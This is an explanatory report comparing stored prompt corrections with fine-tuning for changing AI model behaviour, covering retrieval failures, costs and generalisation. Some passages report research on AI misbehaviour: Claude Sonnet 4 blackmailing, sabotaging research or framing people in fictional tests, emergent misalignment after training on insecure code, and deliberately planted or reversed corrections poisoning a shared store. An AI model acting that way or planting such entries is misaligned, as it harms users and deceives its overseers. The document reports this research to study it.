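*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four conditions for a stored correction to work: the system has to keep it, retrieve it, use it, and perform better as a result. A test that only checks whether a system can find an old fact covers just the first two.

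The simplest failure is that the model never receives the relevant correction. A new question may be worded too differently from the stored one for the program to match them, as with the false time sheet and the party. As a store grows, newer entries can also push an old correction so far down the ranking that the program never selects it again. The model then answers as if the correction had never been made, even though it is still in the store. In the banking study, the model had to decide when to search its notes, so it could also miss a rule by not searching.

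Retrieving the wrong entry can be worse than retrieving nothing. In one of the ethical questions that Madaan and colleagues used, a man looks up an ex-girlfriend on Instagram and is glad that she is less pretty than before. The system retrieved an entry about looking at someone's social media and judged his behaviour good. That entry matched the question but did not concern what was wrong with his behaviour, which, according to the dataset, was judging people by their looks.

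The researchers examined a sample of free-form ethical questions where GPT-3's stated interpretation didn't match the expected one. About 30% of these interpretations were acceptable but worded differently. Another 18% were wrong because the system retrieved an irrelevant entry. In another 50%, the interpretation focused on an unimportant detail, and poor retrieval caused about three in ten of those errors. Retrieval therefore contributed to roughly a third of the mismatches, so a better search would help but leave many errors in place.

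A model may also answer wrongly even with the right correction in its prompt. On the word tasks, retrieved feedback failed to help only about 3% of the time. Failure is more likely with long inputs because, as Du notes, models recall information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from either end. Friedrich and colleagues concede that if the answer is still wrong when the prompt contains a relevant correction, the model itself needs revision, and they suggest updating its weights.

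The opposite failure is that irrelevant text affects a model's answers. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini *worse* at competition mathematics. The prompt they found kept all the original instructions but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on 30 problems, each tried five times, fell from 76% to 10%. An ordinary irrelevant note should do far less damage, because this wording was found by searching for harmful prompts. Still, the result makes it risky to assume from the New York example that a model will ignore text that doesn't apply.

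### Conflicting and planted corrections

Two stored corrections can contradict each other because one is wrong, because the facts have changed, or because each is right in different circumstances. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends handling each case differently and keeping both entries, with their sources, when the evidence is inconclusive. Always trusting the newest entry would let one mistaken user overwrite a correct rule.

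In the banking system, the model may not contradict or weaken a rule it has marked as verified. If two similar situations call for different actions, it writes a single rule with two branches, and each branch must depend on something the customer visibly says or does. This works because the benchmark supplies a correct answer for both situations, but there is no such answer when two people disagree about flying. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that each language or cultural group could have its own store, which would prevent conflict between groups but not within them. Madaan and colleagues tested only one user at a time and leave conflicts between users to future work.

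Deleting a bad correction does not remove the error from any summary or general rule the system has already written using it. A developer can trace the error only if each summary or rule records the entries it came from.

Some bad corrections will be deliberate. Madaan and colleagues assume that nobody gives malicious feedback, but say this is unlikely to hold in practice. Friedrich and colleagues consider an entry whose meaning someone has reversed. "Traveling by plane is good for the environment" would probably be almost as similar to a question about flying as the original correction was, because embeddings mostly capture the subject of a sentence and not whether it is true. A similarity threshold therefore does not protect against such entries. In a shared store, one planted entry could change the answers given to everyone who asks about that subject.

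Zhang and colleagues tested ACE by sometimes replacing its Reflector with one instructed to write harmful lessons. Accuracy at labelling financial terms was 78.3% with no harmful updates and 76.1% when every fifth update was harmful. It fell below 70.7%, the accuracy of a model without notes, only when every update was harmful. These results are encouraging about random noise but provide little evidence about targeted attacks, because a single planted note that affects one kind of question would hardly change the average over the whole test, even if it badly harmed the people asking that question.

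### Values that users should not change

A user of the Revision Transformer can replace its entire store of corrections with their own. Friedrich and colleagues see this as a way to return power over AI from a few companies to ordinary people. But the system retrieves a correction that permits cruelty in the same way as one about air travel. The researchers accept that some values, such as a general moral code, should be changed only through an organised update of the model's weights, not through the store.

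Under that arrangement, the model would have to follow a user's correction about flying but ignore one about hurting people, even when both are equally relevant to the question. Ignoring a correction would then sometimes be a safeguard rather than a failure. The Revision Transformer has no mechanism for distinguishing corrections it should follow from those it should ignore, and the paper doesn't specify who should decide which values belong in which group.

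## What each approach costs

Changing a model's input has drawbacks too, although people argue for it over changing the weights partly on the grounds that retraining is too expensive.

| Cost | Changing the weights | Changing the input |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A large amount in each round | Little or none in advance |
| Extra cost per request | Usually none | Grows with the length of the added text |
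| Human labour | Judging thousands of answers | Writing, testing and maintaining corrections |
| Waiting time | Hours to weeks | Minutes, plus any testing |
| Undoing a correction | Restoring old weights or training again | Deleting the text and anything derived from it |

### A small share of a very large sum

Ouyang and colleagues report computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

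| Training of the 175-billion-weight model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.65% |

Fine-tuning and PPO-ptx together took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining, so the researchers call the cost "modest relative to pretraining". They say data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, but give no dollar figure. They argue that feedback was a better investment than a bigger model, at least for their customers' requests.

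Friedrich and colleagues compare the cost with what a user can afford, and conclude that retraining is infeasible for all but a few companies and institutions. A single processor sustaining a tenth of a petaflop per second would need 600 days for the PPO-ptx run, and about 350 gigabytes of memory just to hold the weights at two bytes each. Their conclusion can be true even if the cost was manageable for OpenAI, which already had the machines and had already paid for pretraining.

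### When training costs less than a longer prompt

Training is a one-off expense in each round, while a correction in the prompt uses computation every time the model reads it. At some number of requests, the two are equal. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. If a round of training takes $C$ operations, the model has $N$ weights and the corrections add $k$ tokens to each request, the break-even number of requests is

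$$
n = \frac{C}{2Nk} = \frac{60 \times 8.64 \times 10^{19}}{2 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times 100} \approx \frac{5.2 \times 10^{21}}{3.5 \times 10^{13}} \approx 148 \text{ million}.
$$

A product that handles 57 requests per second reaches about 148 million requests in 30 days, while a business with 1,000 requests a day would need about 400 years.

The break-even point depends heavily on the length of the corrections. If they add 1,000 tokens to each request, training breaks even after 14.8 million requests. With the 18,282 tokens of notes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it breaks even after about 810,000. Model size matters less, because a larger model needs more computation for both training and reading. How often the developer retrains matters a great deal, because each round has to break even before the next one replaces it.

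The calculation omits labels and failed experiments, which make training more expensive, and prompt caching, which makes the added text cheaper. It also omits attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Attention would add only a few per cent for prompts of about 2,000 tokens, GPT-3's limit, but much more for very long prompts.

A more serious problem is that 100 tokens of corrections may not achieve what training does. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The break-even point therefore applies only to faults that both methods can fix.

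### What training costs in 2026

Full retraining is no longer the usual choice for small developers. LoRA adapters need less hardware than full retraining, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explains in a report on Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines. Customers send examples, and Tinker trains an adapter on its own machines and charges by the token.

Suppose a developer trains three times on 1,000 corrected answers of 500 tokens each, for a total of 1.5 million tokens. The prices below come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

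| Model | Weights | Price per million training tokens | Cost of this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $1.463 | $2.19 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $8.42 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $48.00 |

Inkling is cheap for its size because it uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token. Making 20 attempts to find good training settings would cost about $168, so the careful search that Friedrich and colleagues objected to now requires more skill than money.

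Input tokens on Inkling cost $1.87 per million, so adding 100 tokens of corrections to each request costs as much as this training after 45,000 requests. If the service can reuse its work from recently processing the same text, the price falls to $0.374 per million and the break-even point rises to 225,000 requests. Both break-even points are far below 148 million, mainly because training a model to imitate 1,000 answers takes much less computation than InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

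Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to write answers, which costs $4.68 per million tokens on Inkling. Its cost can also be hard to predict. OpenAI charges for this kind of training by time, according to its *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API*, so difficult problems, which the model reasons about for longer, cost more.

Many developers can't fine-tune the model they want at any listed price. For those who depend on OpenAI's models, access is now a bigger obstacle than computation. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1, at $25 per million training tokens, and for its smaller version, and the service is closed to new users. Running a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, while the much newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10.

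### What extra text costs in 2026

Providers now offer large discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. OpenAI reduces the price of cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a reduction from $8 to $0.20 for Claude Fable 5.2.

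The table gives the cost of adding the same text to one million requests, excluding the small charge for storing it in the cache.

| Text added to each request | GPT-6.2 Astra, no cache | GPT-6.2 Astra, cached | Claude Fable 5.2, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | $800 | $40 | $20 |
| 1,000 tokens | $8,000 | $400 | $200 |
| 18,282 tokens | $146,000 | $7,300 | $3,700 |

Caching helps most when requests arrive close together. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and twice the normal price for an hour. The five-minute option saves money after one reuse and the hour-long option after two. For a product that gets one request a day, caching would add the surcharge without any benefit.

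A fixed system prompt suits caching because it is the same for everyone. Corrections retrieved for each question usually don't, because they change from one request to the next. Searching for corrections can also cost more than having the model read them. OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to its file search tool, or $2,500 for a million requests, which is about three times the uncached price of reading 100 tokens in each request on GPT-6.2 Astra. Storage costs little by comparison. The first gigabyte is free, and tens of thousands of one-sentence corrections take up only a few megabytes.

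These prices weaken an older argument for fine-tuning. OpenAI once promoted it as a way to train a model on more examples than fit in a prompt, while reducing cost and delay. Many current Claude models accept prompts of up to a million tokens, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token for long and short prompts. Long prompts still take time to process, though, and a model can overlook a correction in the middle.

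### Paying for human judgment

Human labels can cost far more than computation. Lambert estimates that a small six-week contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000. The buyer will probably discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality. He doesn't give a price per comparison, and larger contracts vary widely.

Including the cost of labels in the InstructGPT break-even calculation also requires a price for the computation. At the price per operation implied by Inkling's reading charge, the PPO-ptx run would cost about $118,000, and 100 extra tokens on a model with 175 billion weights would cost about $0.0008.

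| What the calculation includes | Break-even with 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|
| PPO-ptx computation only | 148 million requests |
| Computation and a $500,000 label contract | 775 million requests |
| The same, with 95% off the extra text through caching | 15 billion requests |

This estimate is rough because it applies 2026 prices to a 2022 model, and the contract may cover more or less work than InstructGPT's labels required. Still, it suggests that labels and caching affect the total far more than attention would. If a developer can cut the number of labels tenfold, as online RLHF did in simulation, most of the increase from labels disappears.

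The comparison also favours written corrections over training, because it leaves out the work of finding mistakes and of writing and testing the corrections. Friedrich and colleagues argue that their system needs little labour because the base model already answered 63% of their moral questions correctly, so users need to correct only the rest. But users have to read every answer to find the 37% that are wrong. This work takes users' time even if a company doesn't pay them for it.

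Training can also waste labour. Lambert warns in *Lecture 8* that companies spend millions on human data and use only part of it. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead.

### Waiting for a correction

A cluster sustaining 10 petaflops would finish the PPO-ptx run in six days. Collecting the labels can easily take longer. According to Lambert, buyers have to book experts such as mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, and can't simply postpone the work if their model isn't ready. Cursor's five-hour cycle avoids this wait by using the reactions of the product's existing users.

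A new prompt or stored correction can take effect with the next request, as when OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt before the slower rollback. This speed advantage over a new model shrinks if the developer runs the same regression and behaviour tests on both, because either way the developer has to wait for the results.

### Undoing a correction

Stored text is easy to inspect. A program can record which entries it gave the model before each answer, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest showing those entries to the user. If a developer suspects that an entry caused a bad answer, they can remove the entry and ask the question again a few times.

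The same test on a training example means training the model without it. Each step of training starts from weights that all the earlier steps have changed. In simplified form,

$$
\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta\, g_t(\phi_t),
$$

where $\phi_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $g_t$ is the direction calculated from the next batch of examples. Leaving out one batch changes the weights at the next step, and therefore every later direction too. Subtracting the batch's original update would leave these later effects in place. RLHF complicates this further, because a bad comparison first changes the reward model, which then scores thousands of other answers.

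A developer has several imperfect ways to undo a trained-in correction.

| Method | What it undoes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Everything learned since then | Loses good corrections too |
| Remove a LoRA adapter | Everything that adapter learned | Works only if the correction is in a separate adapter |
| Retrain without the bad data | The direct influence of that data | Requires another training run |
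| Train further on the opposite behaviour | The visible behaviour, if it succeeds | May leave traces or damage other abilities |

Retraining takes especially large amounts of compute when every round continues from the last. If a bad batch entered in round three and the developer finds it after round eight, the developer has to repeat six rounds. At 60 petaflop/s-days each, that comes to 360 petaflop/s-days, or about 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Developers who restart each policy from the supervised model and pool their comparisons can just drop the bad batch from the pool and train the next version as usual.

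Evidence on whether further training can remove a correction is mixed and mostly indirect. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model soon adapted when preferences were reversed, while Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies did not recover with further training. Neither experiment tested whether further training erased what the model had learned earlier or only stopped it from affecting the answers.

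*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* concludes that it is much harder to delete a record, trace its source or make it expire when it is held in a model's weights than when it is in an external store. It adds that even successful edits to a fact in the weights can damage unrelated abilities. These are a survey's judgments, not measurements of how often deletion works. Until there is better evidence, a developer who must remove private information should assume that the model has to be retrained without it.

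A store can't remove information that is already in a model's weights. Friedrich and colleagues, citing Italy's ban on ChatGPT, present their system as a practical way to comply with European privacy law. A stored entry can stop the model from repeating something about a person, but it doesn't change the weights. Deleting an entry erases information completely only if that information was never anywhere else.

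### Keeping a store consistent

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on systems that keep information between tasks. They found much more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it, and they consider rollback the rarest capability. They also describe deletions that miss some of the copies and summaries made from an entry, and old summaries that override newer evidence because the search ranks them higher.

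To delete entries reliably, a developer therefore needs to record in advance each entry's source, who it applies to, whether newer information can replace it, and which summaries or decisions used it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, tracking sources and deleting entries require more resources as a store grows, while outdated and conflicting entries make searches less accurate.

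Checking every pair of entries for contradictions quickly becomes expensive as a store grows. The larger of the Revision Transformer's two selected stores had 32,912 entries, which make about 542 million pairs. At 100 input tokens per pair, checking them all with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $108,000 for the input alone, close to the estimated price of the PPO-ptx computation. Comparing each entry with only its ten closest matches would cost about $66, but it would miss contradictions between entries with very different wording, such as two opposite rules about lying that describe different situations.

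### Replacing the model

A developer can also lose a correction when the provider retires the model. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform after 6 January 2027, and on 14 January it will shut down GPT-4.1 and every fine-tuned version of it. A developer who trains a correction on the last day will have it for just over a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. Thinking Machines retired 19 models from its service on one day in June 2026. Those were open models, so a customer with a copy of an adapter may be able to run it elsewhere, but only with the model it was trained on.

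Corrections written into a prompt are easier to move. When OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its tool for storing reusable prompts, it told developers to copy the prompts into their software. A developer who changes models still has to test the old corrections on the new one. Some may fix mistakes that the new model no longer makes, and those only add to the cost of each request.

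## How much feedback each approach needs

A correction is worth collecting only if it improves later answers, and developers usually have far fewer corrections than questions. Friedrich and colleagues designed the Revision Transformer for this situation, which they call sparsity. Feedback can be sparse because there are few judgments in total, or because the judgments leave out most of the cases the model will be used on.

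Having too few corrections and having corrections on too few topics are separate problems. Ten corrections may be enough for a tool that handles only five kinds of request. A model that must answer medical questions gets no help with them from a hundred thousand corrections about air travel.

A stored correction affects only the answers to questions that retrieve it, whereas training on the same correction changes weights that the model uses for every question. Training can therefore improve or worsen answers that nobody has corrected.

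### What a store gains from its coverage

Let $h$ be the share of questions for which a store supplies a correction, $a_1$ the accuracy on those questions and $a_0$ the accuracy on the rest. Out of $N$ questions, $hN$ get a correction, and the model answers $a_1 hN$ of them correctly. It also answers $a_0(1-h)N$ of the others correctly. Adding the two and dividing by $N$ gives the overall accuracy

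$$
A = h\,a_1 + (1-h)\,a_0.
$$

With 29,825 entries, the Revision Transformer found no match for about 5,000 of its 40,000 test questions, so $h$ was 0.875. Overall accuracy was 86%, and the language model scored 63% without a store. If it also scored 63% on the unmatched questions, its accuracy on the matched ones was

$$
a_1 = \frac{0.86 - 0.125 \times 0.63}{0.875} \approx 0.89.
$$

The 63% is an assumption, and the surprisingly large rise to 91% with 32,912 entries casts some doubt on it. Whatever the model scored on the unmatched questions, its accuracy on the matched ones must have been between 84% and 98%.

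A store with low coverage improves overall accuracy only slightly. By the same formula and with the same two accuracies, covering 10% of questions raises overall accuracy from 63% to about 66%.

How fast coverage grows depends on how varied the questions are. Suppose they fall into $K$ equally common kinds, one correction covers a whole kind, and each correction comes from a random question. The chance that a given kind is still uncovered after $n$ corrections is $(1-1/K)^n$, so expected coverage is

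$$
h(n) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n.
$$

| Corrections | 5 kinds of question | 500 kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In practice, some kinds of question are much more common than others. The common kinds come up early, so coverage rises faster at first and more slowly later. The table also assumes that matching works better than it does. Each of Madaan and colleagues' word tasks had only five kinds of request, yet most of the improvement took about 300 questions, perhaps because one explanation didn't match every phrasing.

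### What training does to uncovered cases

The same formula works for a trained model, except that training can also change accuracy on the uncovered questions. Call the new value $a_0'$. If the original model was equally accurate on both groups, training improves overall accuracy only when

$$
h\,(a_1 - a_0) > (1-h)\,(a_0 - a_0').
$$

Suppose the corrections cover 10% of questions and raise accuracy on them by 26 points. That adds 2.6 points overall, and a fall of 2.9 points on the other questions would cancel the gain. If the corrections cover only 1% of questions, a fall of 0.3 points would cancel it, which is probably too small to detect with a 1,000-question test.

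Hu and colleagues' experiment with false premises shows how much the cases not covered can matter. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found a false premise in about 13% of the questions in the WildChat sample they read. The last column below applies that share to MACAW's results, counting a missed false premise and a false alarm as equally bad.

| Training | False premises caught | Sound questions left alone | All questions handled correctly |
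|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 100% | 88% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 76% | 77% |
| 256 pairs and some ordinary questions | 72.1% | 98.2% | 95% |

Training on the pairs alone fixed most of the fault but would still have made the model worse for this mix of users. Adding the ordinary questions, which corrected nothing themselves, made the update useful instead of harmful. The exact percentages don't matter much, because the calculation combines two different sets of questions.

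### Does fine-tuning need a large dataset?

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 80 short texts, each a question with an answer that reflected a chosen set of values. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models' answers to be closer to those values, and the effect was greater in larger models. This is evidence against the later claim by Friedrich and colleagues that even adapters and similar methods need a large dataset.

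In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, without reinforcement learning. Raters found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little more training to express it in the right form.

Both projects started with models that had little or no training in following instructions, so a few examples could make a large difference. A model that has already been through many rounds has less room to improve, and further training can damage more of what it has learned. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to follow instructions, to imitate the answers in about 14,000 WildChat conversations. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on general requests and from 81.9 to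 73.2 on explicit instructions. Older and often weaker models had written those answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Training the original model on the same conversations by self-distillation, which uses the users' replies, raised its score on general requests from 37.9 to 46.1.

Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always need a large dataset. Eighty texts, 256 pairs or 1,000 answers can be enough when they all teach the same change, such as a different tone or a habit of questioning premises. A collection of unrelated facts or opinions is more likely to need a large dataset, because learning one of them does little to change the model's answer about another. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning often takes hundreds to thousands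 of examples to generalise well. The paper also tests how far a model can use a new fact beyond the form in which it learned it.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. They used invented facts, so the model couldn't already know the answers.

One dataset had 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, the training text always put the name before the description, such as Daphne Barrington before "directed *A Journey Through Time*". The test gave the description first and asked the model to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25%. Other training examples had put the description first,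 and the fine-tuned model always preferred the names from those examples, whatever the description.

The gap between the prompt and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. In one, the model learned 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and then had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The prompt still worked better. Another test used 2,200 short articles about an invented system of 110 categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts there, probably because other facts in the articles implied the same answer. Neither method did well on categories for which the material gave only one fact.

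These results mean that a model trained on a correction may recall it in only one direction. For example, if a company trains its assistant on the correction that the Leeds office now handles refunds, the assistant may answer correctly when a customer asks who handles refunds, but not when an employee asks what the Leeds office does. A regression test that only repeats the original question would miss this failure.

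The experiment is weaker evidence for a store of corrections than it first appears, because the model had the entire dataset in its prompt, or an eighth of it for the largest datasets, whereas a store supplies only the entries that match. Another test required the model to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to conclude that all troff are yomp. A store would have to retrieve both statements. The Revision Transformer inserted at most one correction per question in its main experiments, so it could not have supplied both. Putting everything in the prompt also has a limit. The researchers reduced the largest datasets partly because the facts began to interfere with one another as the prompt grew.

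Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning without collecting more feedback. Before training, they asked a model to write out what followed from each sentence. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could infer that zax are shorter than trillips. In a second version, the model had the whole dataset in its prompt and wrote inferences that linked one document to the others. Adding these sentences to the training data raised the fine-tuned model's score to about the level of the prompted model's on the celebrity test, and often above it on the invented categories.

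This method uses less human labour but more computation, so it should suit developers who have few corrections but enough computing power to process each one thoroughly. It would also multiply any mistake, because the consequences of a wrong correction would be wrong too. The main experiments used only one model, invented words and multiple-choice scoring, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real product.

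### Adapting to one person

Teaching a model a style preference doesn't seem to require thousands of examples, which a single user couldn't supply. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested self-distillation with a simulated user. It made a large difference after 50 interactions, and after 200 a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 95% of the time.

So little feedback was enough partly because a preference for short, casual answers applies to almost every request, which makes each interaction evidence about all the others. An opinion about flying, by contrast, is relevant to very few requests and might never come up in 50 interactions.

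The researchers also compared the trained model with one that had a full description of the user's preferences in its prompt. The trained model did as well as the prompted one, and sometimes better. But the description took effect immediately, so users who can say what they want may get most of the benefit by writing a sentence or two. Training has a clearer advantage when people can react to an answer but can't explain their taste.

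In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. A person who used the model ten times a day would need five months to reach 1,500 interactions. Real users would also be less consistent than the simulated ones and wouldn't always reply. In the first test, the same model simulated the user and judged the results, so it may have rated the adaptation higher than a person would.

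### Corrections that spread too little

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that fine-tuning on thousands of examples can barely change a behaviour, even when the examples closely resemble the test. Their tests were fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of tests on average. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant had a similar opportunity and did not take it.

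| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers instructed the model that wrote the examples to, for instance, be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed this instruction from the prompt before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, so the improvement from 15% to 3% came from how it explained its choice.

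In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. These examples were the least like the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar scenarios. The 10,000 original examples averaged 3,000 tokens each, so 3 million tokens would be about 1,000 conversations of that length.

The quality of the answers mattered far more than the number of examples. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, barely less often than before training.

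Training on cases like the test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the broader problem was solved.

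The researchers had a model write the examples, so their results are more about which corrections to write than about how many corrections people must supply. They tested mainly medium-sized and small Claude models, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic overall in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The claim appears in a research plan, but it comes from a team that investigates such failures.

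Results also conflict on whether the effects of broad training last. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, which together cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports nearly the opposite for midtraining, which is extra training on documents between pretraining and the later stages. Documents about badly behaved AIs made OpenAI's model worse on tests that resembled those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests.

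Differences in the later training may explain part of this conflict. Like the documents, Anthropic's reinforcement learning aimed to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI's reasoning training had a different purpose. If this explanation is right, a correction is more likely to last when later rounds keep reinforcing it.

However, narrow training can have effects beyond the cases it covers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained the target model for only about half an hour on one processor. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes were selected from many attempts and targeted faults that public benchmarks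 already measure, so a developer's first attempt may not generalize as well.

### Corrections that spread too far

Training can also spread a lesson nobody intended. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the best-known case, an experiment by Betley and colleagues in 2025.

In a 2025 paper, researchers reported fine-tuning several models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

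Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code presented as educational did not have the effect either, so the security holes alone can't account for the change. One plausible explanation is that the models learned what kind of assistant would give such an answer. An assistant that hides a security hole from a user is untrustworthy, while one that shows a student the same hole is helpful.

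The same explanation would fit the success of Anthropic's advice examples. Kutasov and colleagues hoped that training on some of a character's traits would bring out the rest. If this is right, a few examples can affect a wide range of behavior when they are strong evidence of the assistant's character, and whether the effect is good or bad depends on the character they imply.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two larger Qwen models. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and its alignment score fell after training on insecure code. Training changed all the weights in the GPT models but only a LoRA adapter in the Qwen models. A correction made with an adapter is easy to remove, but it can still change the model's behavior on subjects outside the training examples.

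Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varied between questions, which makes it easy to miss. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could partly predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This might eventually help developers choose which questions to test. The researchers also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Adjusting the training settings may therefore be a poor substitute for checking the examples.

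Ordinary corrections are not deliberately harmful, so these experiments don't show how often normal feedback has such effects. But a labeler or user who approves working code without noticing a security hole creates an example much like those in the experiments. If that example is kept in a store, it could affect only the requests that retrieve it, but if the model is trained on it, the developer has to look for its effects across all kinds of requests.

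### Ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand corrections

These measurements come from different models and tasks, so turning them into advice takes judgment.

With about ten corrections, it is sensible to include them all in every prompt. At 50 tokens each, they add only 500 tokens, and the system doesn't need a search step that might miss the relevant one. Hu and colleagues measured a large benefit from putting four pairs of examples in GPT-3's prompt, though two other models barely improved. Training on ten corrections is rarely worthwhile, though this is a judgment rather than a measured result. Checking that the training did no harm elsewhere would take far more than ten test questions. If all ten mistakes have the same cause, one general instruction may replace the corrections, provided the developer also tests it on questions the model already answered well.

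A thousand corrections could be examples of one fault or separate facts, so the developer should first sort them by cause. The experiments with 256 pairs and with LIMA's 1,000 answers measured what training can do when the examples have a common purpose. If several hundred corrections concern the same fault, fine-tuning is a reasonable choice. The developer should mix in ordinary questions, explain the reasons in the example answers and test the model on some cases that look nothing like the training data. Separate facts should go in a store. With 10,000 equally common kinds of question and the Revision Transformer's accuracies, storing a thousand facts would raise overall accuracy by only about 2.5 points, but they could still matter a great deal to the people who ask those questions.

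With a hundred thousand corrections, quantity is probably no longer the main limit. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The Revision Transformer did as well with 29,825 selected entries as with 398,468, and in simulation Asghari and colleagues matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. These results suggest that a developer with this much feedback should put more effort into choosing and checking it than into collecting more. The developer should probably also train on whatever ought to hold for every user. Counting the corrections for each subject is useful too, because if 99,990 concern refunds and ten concern fraud, the developer still has only ten for fraud.

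## Direct comparisons, and ways of combining the two

Most evidence on training versus stored text comes from separate experiments with different models, tasks and amounts of feedback. A few recent studies give one model the same tasks in the same order and vary only how it learns from them, but their results conflict. In one, putting past attempts in the prompt raised the success rate more than twice as much as training did. In another, training nearly tripled the success rate, while adding text to the prompt didn't help.

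### Learning how one environment works

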